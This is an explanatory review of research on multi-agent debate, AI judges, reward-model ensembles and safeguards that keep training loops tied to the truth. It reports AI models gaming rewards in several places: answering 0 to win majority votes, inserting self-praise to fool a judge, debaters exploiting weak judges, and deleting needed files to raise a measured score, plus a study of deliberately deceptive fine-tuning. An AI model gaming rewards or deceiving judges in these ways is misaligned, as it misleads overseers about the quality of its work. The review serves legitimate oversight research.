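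A discussion among different models should draw on more knowledge than one among copies of the same model. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) first tested five discussion methods on groups of identical models. No method significantly beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They then chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each contribution. With the simplest method, this mixed discussion averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for copies of GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for copies of Llama.

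The researchers didn't compare discussion among different models with a simple vote among them, so that gain doesn't show that discussion was necessary. GPT-4o-mini alone, when told to reason step by step, also averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared mixed groups' votes before and after two rounds of discussion. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B.

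| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups of models on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The group with one of each model gained accuracy on two benchmarks, but GPT-4o-mini alone did better on all three. Overall, models changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Promising them a reward for correct answers didn't help.

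The newer models that Ferreira and colleagues tested were better at revising their answers. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly two to one (7.6% against 4.0% of cases), and almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. Even so, 80 teams of three different models averaged 88.4% after discussion, while a vote on nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Teams of four different models did about as well either way. Mixing models helped weaker teams, some of which beat their best member by 10 points or more, but a vote without discussion was enough to get that benefit.

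### Groups that start out wrong

Hu, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, asked whether a system could block a model's harmful revisions and keep the helpful ones. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the system must determine whether that answer was right, which self-evaluation already fails to do. Across six model families, the best signals available ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 89% of the time. Adjusting the models' internal activations changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together.

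The argument is sound for harmful changes but less exact for helpful ones. Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as helpful, but on a multiple-choice question the new answer may also be wrong.

Hu then let groups of models revise their answers together. On TruthfulQA, groups ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time if most members began right, and 0% to 32% of the time if most began wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models made no difference. In all three runs, mixed groups scored lower (60% to 66%) than their best member (71% to 77%). When a minority had the right answer, the majority prevailed 71% to 100% of the time.

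These group results are weaker evidence than they appear. A group that starts mostly wrong would usually get the wrong answer by majority vote too, so the results show that discussion failed to correct the group, not that it made the answers worse. Panels also normally do worse than their best member even without discussion. The figures for outvoted minorities come from only about 5 to 21 questions, and the groups were small, came mostly from one model family, and answered only multiple-choice questions.

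Other evidence suggests that discussion can sometimes correct a wrong majority. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, it overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in mixed teams and 42.9% in teams of identical models. Those models could read one another's reasoning, whereas the models in Hu's individual tests saw only how the others had answered. Many of the overturned errors may also have been slips, which are easier to correct than the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets. Using more models and more varied ones may therefore not help on questions that mislead most of them, as Hu found, but may still help on others.

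### Debate before a judge

In adversarial debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a judge too weak to find a mistake can still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters and tested four judges on nine sets of questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set.

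Debate compared less favourably with a judge answering alone. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. When there was no hidden article, debate helped little or not at all, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged less accurately after reading a debate between two copies of itself than when it answered directly. More rounds of debate made no significant difference.

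In another test, the model chose which answer to defend, which is closer to self-evaluation. Judges usually accepted its choice, right or wrong, when no opponent argued against it. Adding an opponent to debate the model led judges to reject far more of its wrong choices, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

That would be useful in training, where accepted errors do lasting harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies the idea to reward labels by showing a weak judge a critic's argument alongside a stronger model's answer. But a bad argument can still persuade a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that training debaters with a weaker judge has raised accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

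### When discussion adds information

For discussion to beat a vote, right answers must influence the group more than wrong ones do. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two ways of doing this. First, they sampled ten answers and started the discussion with five that differed as much as possible. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of discussions that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. Second, they used known answers to train the models to state accurate confidence scores and to take one another's scores into account.

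In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, confidence scores change the chance of a right answer. If two of the five answers are right and count double because the models are surer of them, the weights for right and wrong answers go from 4 and 6 to 8 and 9, and the chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 47%. If the models are surer of their wrong answers, the same rule lowers that chance.

With both changes, discussion beat a plain vote by 36.1% to 33.5% for Qwen and by 35.2% to 29.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, which wasn't in the training data. On MMLU, the gains were half a point or less. Discussion also had an advantage in the comparison because it generated about 30 answers per question, while the vote used five.

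In Hu's tests, models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when facing a unanimous wrong group as when facing a divided one. A developer should therefore collect every judge's verdict before any of them sees the others', and keep those first verdicts, because judges that agree only after discussion haven't voted independently.

Discussion adds information when one model offers something the others can check, such as a calculation, a quotation from a source or the result of a test. If the models are told only how many others disagree, they get no new evidence about the question and can do little except conform. In that case, the developer would do better to count the answers the models give independently.

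## What keeps a training loop tied to the truth?

A training loop goes wrong when the reward can rise without the answers becoming more accurate. Developers have tried to prevent this by adding judges, asking each question in a second way, supplying some true answers and stopping training early. Extra judges and reworked questions help when they lead to different errors. Only a source outside the models, such as an answer key, the result of running a program or a human checker, can expose an error that all the models share.

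### Several reward models in place of one

The early work used reward models, which learn from preference labels to score answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a small reward model on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, and in some runs they made a quarter of the training labels wrong. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

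The researchers first drew up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. Quality, as scored by the larger model, never fell under the two cautious rules, but it fell under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone only reduced the problem, and preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the final answers were clearly worse.

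All five copies came from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that matters. At each of three sizes, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate the same answers, probably because fine-tuning changes little of what a model learned in pretraining.

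The researchers used reward models to pick the best of many summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the chosen summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% when five from one pretraining run did, and 90% when five from different pretraining runs did.

Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some errors. When a chatbot trained on their average helpfulness score, the share of its answers containing a list rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the answers far from anything the reward models learned from, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

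Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a mathematical account of both results. If training maximises the reward *r* minus λ times a penalty for leaving the starting model π₀, the ideal outcome gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / λ).

An answer that the reward overrates by *e* therefore has odds exp(*e* / λ) times too high, relative to an answer it scores correctly. With λ = 1, if one reward model overrates a wrong answer by 3 points, that answer's odds are about 20 times too high. If two other reward models score it correctly and the three scores are averaged, the error falls to 1 point and the factor to 2.7. If all three overrate it by 3 points, the factor is still 20, and with λ = 0.5 it is about 400. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging enough reward models removes the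 harm from unbiased errors, but not from shared ones.

Extra reward models need no answer key, so a developer can use them for any task, including essays and advice. But pretraining several is expensive, and using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they make different errors. The panel of four models described earlier, whose scores were averaged, still rewarded wrong answers after enough training.

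### Learning from other models' answers

Different models can also learn from one another's answers instead of from scores. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The three models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer becomes the reference. For each earlier answer, the method measures how much it raises the probability that its own author gives to the reference:

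*r* = log *p*(reference | question, own answer) − log *p*(reference | question).

Each model then trains on its own answer with a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(*r* / 3)), so an answer that already points to the reference counts for less. The order of the models changes with each pass through the questions.

Average accuracy rose by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. Training each model on its own majority answers raised it by only 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 points. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The gains levelled off within five passes.

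It isn't clear that the weights produce these gains. Feng and colleagues argue that the weights push each model towards the joint answer. But an earlier model trains on the answer it wrote itself, so a large weight on an answer that conflicts with the reference makes that answer more likely. The gains may instead come from training on answers that the models wrote after reading the others' work.

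Peer prediction proper is an older idea from economics, for getting honest reports from people when nobody can check them. It rewards a report for how well it predicts other reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The second participant's score is

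log *P*(first answer | second answer) − log *P*(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge recovered less. The same training had little effect on a Llama model without the deceptive fine-tuning, so it seems to restore honesty more than it adds knowledge.

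A theorem behind the method states that if all participants share the same prior beliefs, none can expect to gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. But a participant can honestly believe a false answer, and a common misconception predicts other models' answers very well. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive.

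Peer prediction works on free text, where a vote can't count matching answers. For 37,000 questions, it took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge. It suits tasks where the main worry is that a model will hide what it knows. It gives little protection against false beliefs that most participants hold.

### A second view of the same question

Majority voting fails when a model finds an answer that wins every vote. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with majority voting that correctly worked out that a fraction equalled 109/33 and that 109 and 33 added up to 142, but then gave its final answer as 0. Rahman and colleagues saw the same shortcut.

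The researchers tried two remedies, both of which take the label from a source other than the answers being rewarded. In the first, a larger model rephrases each question, and the model in training answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa.

In the second, a slow-moving copy of the model supplies the label. The copy answers each question eight times, and its majority answer decides which of the current model's answers earn a reward. After every update, the copy's parameters become

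α × copy + (1 − α) × current model,

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, a hundred updates replace about 63% of the copy. At 0.9999, they replace about 1%.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO, the hard set on which Shafayat and colleagues' model had collapsed.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
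|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4% | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| Model's own majority answer | 78.6% | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Majority answer to the rewritten question | 78.4% | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Slow-moving copy's majority answer | 80.6% | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Copy's majority answer to the rewritten question | 81.6% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 83.6% | 49.4% |

The slow-moving copy kept training stable on every set of questions. Rewriting the questions without using the copy kept training stable on MATH, but training still collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the DAPO questions were harder to vary. Rewriting also has a simpler weakness, since a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both versions of a question. A copy that hasn't yet learned this shortcut still gives real answers, so the shortcut earns no reward.

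Some of the benefit of rewriting questions probably comes from having more of them. When Qwen3 8B trained on MATH, its accuracy on school mathematics was 89.8% with plain majority voting on the original questions. Accuracy was 93.5% when the model voted on original and rewritten questions separately, and 93.7% when each version supplied the other's label.

Both methods need extra computation because the program has to generate more answers, and rewriting also needs another model. Neither corrects a false belief. A model that has learned the wrong formula will use it however someone words the question, and so will its copy. Like plain majority voting, the methods don't work for essays.

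### True answers for a few questions

Rentschler and Roberts found that they could prevent the collapse, in which their model's reward rose while its mathematical accuracy fell sharply, by giving the judge a small number of true answers. For a fraction of the training questions, they put the true answer into the judge's prompt before asking whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when they did this for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

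They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. A more specific explanation is that the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "yes", which penalized a confident "no" very heavily. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest, correct solution gets a probability of 90% from a judge that doesn't see the true answer and 99% from one that does. A convincing wrong solution gets 99% from the first judge and 0.1% from the second.

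| Share of questions with a true answer | Average gain in reward from the convincing wrong solution |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 × 0 + 0.095 = +0.095 |
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.095 − 0.01 × 6.90 = +0.025 |
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.095 − 0.10 × 6.90 = −0.604 |

Cheating raises the reward by log(0.99 / 0.90), or 0.095, when the judge has no true answer, and lowers it by log(0.99 / 0.001), or 6.90, when the judge has one. Cheating therefore stops raising the average reward once the judge has true answers to about 1.4% of the questions. If the reward were the probability itself rather than its logarithm, the share would have to be about 8%.

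The training algorithm may matter too. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted each group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, did not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it would put every question on the same scale and remove most of the extra weight of a heavy penalty. A 1% share might then have much less effect.

A few known answers can protect many questions because the model's bad habits were general. Repeating the result works on any question, so penalizing it on one question discourages it on others. But a false belief is specific, so known answers in arithmetic won't correct a wrong belief about a drug dose. The experiment also drew its known answers from the same school mathematics as the other questions, so it didn't test whether they protect a different subject. If only mathematics questions had known answers, a model could learn to be careful in mathematics but merely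 convincing in other subjects.

Another of their experiments gives limited evidence about combining the two kinds of reward. The model trained on reading-comprehension questions with known answers and also earned a reward when it judged that the text supported its answer. The researchers then tested it on new passages that contradict common knowledge, where the right answer is whatever the passage states. Accuracy was 61.8% after training on known answers alone and 70.4% with both rewards. But on the kinds of question used in training, average accuracy was lower with both rewards, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%.

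Providing true answers for 1% of 10,000 questions requires 100 answers, a manageable number for most developers. The difficulty is finding suitable ones, because essays and open-ended advice have no single correct answer, and nobody may yet know the answer to a research question.

### Checks that a program can run

In some tasks, a program can check part of the output even though no program can score the whole. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that predicts what a computer will show after an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The model learned to include praise for its own output in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

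The team made three changes. For part of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25 points, and the team combined the judge's scores and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1. The team also instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the real output was predictable. Finally, a filter passed only the prediction to the judge, so praise in the model's reasoning couldn't affect the score. The team reports that the changes worked, but it introduced them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

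The program's share of the reward looks too small to stop self-praise on its own. If each reward weights the judge's scores and the program's check 9 to 1, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while praise that raises all five of the judge's scores by one adds 4.5 points. The exact-match rule may therefore have helped a lot to prevent self-praise.

A reward can draw on the real output and still work poorly. The team also tried showing the judge the real output and asking whether the new model's prediction or the starting model's was closer to it. Training progressed slowly because the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible.

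In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) removed the judge. They had Qwen2.5 7B write code to free storage space on simulated computers, and kept its attempts for training only if free space actually increased. In separate tests, the average space gained per run rose from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes after one round of training, and to 25.6 after twelve.

The researchers claim that this makes reward hacking unsustainable, which is far more than an experiment with one small model can show. Free space is easy to measure, but a program can also create it by deleting files that someone needs. Some runs ended because the model had damaged the system too badly to continue. A check like this is only as good as the match between what it measures and what the developer wants. Writing one takes expert time, and many tasks, such as giving advice, have no quick result to measure.

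### Stopping early, fixed judges and audits

Stopping training early limits how long the model can exploit the judge's mistakes, though it adds no information to the reward. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when accuracy on test questions began to fall would have avoided the collapse they observed, but the judge would have remained just as easy to fool. The developer also gives up any later improvement and needs questions with known answers to see when accuracy falls. With 200 such questions and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline. Average accuracy can also rise while the model becomes more consistently wrong on some questions.

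A fixed judge can't drift, but a model can still learn to fool it, as in the Countdown experiment. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, accuracy likewise peaked and then fell with fixed SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges.

A fixed judge also can't benefit from what the model learns. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the copy that supplied the labels, accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO fell from 80.6% to 78.0% for Qwen3 8B and from 49.8% to 45.0% for Llama. A copy that is updated slowly is a reasonable compromise, although it will eventually pick up any error the model keeps making.

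For tasks without an answer key, the remaining option is for people to check a sample. Rentschler and Roberts recommend regular audits by people or programs but did not test them. A few hundred checks are enough to show whether errors are common. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge accepted and find no mistakes, the error rate among all accepted answers is probably below 1%. If they find 30 mistakes, it is probably between 7% and 14%.

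An audit can easily miss a rare but serious error, and it describes the model only at the time of the check. Kenton and colleagues' model was imitating its judge's commentary long before training ended, so a single audit at the end would have come too late. Auditors also need enough time and knowledge to check the substance. Expert audits are therefore expensive in medicine and law, and they may not be possible for work beyond what the available experts can judge.

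### Which safeguards suit which tasks

Developers can combine these safeguards, and the best combination depends on what they can check. The table gives a starting point for five kinds of task.

| Task | Most useful safeguards | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a final answer | True answers for a random sample, with a slow-moving copy to label the rest | Wrong methods that the copy shares, and faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
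| Programming | Tests that run, with audits of code that passes | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Predicting or controlling a computer | Exact checks where the result is predictable, with a judge for the rest | Plausible errors in the unchecked part, and harmful ways to pass the check |
| Factual questions | Known answers from every subject, with audits against reliable sources | False beliefs about facts outside the sample |
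| Essays and advice | Reward models with different pretraining, early stopping and expert audits | Qualities that both judges and readers overrate |
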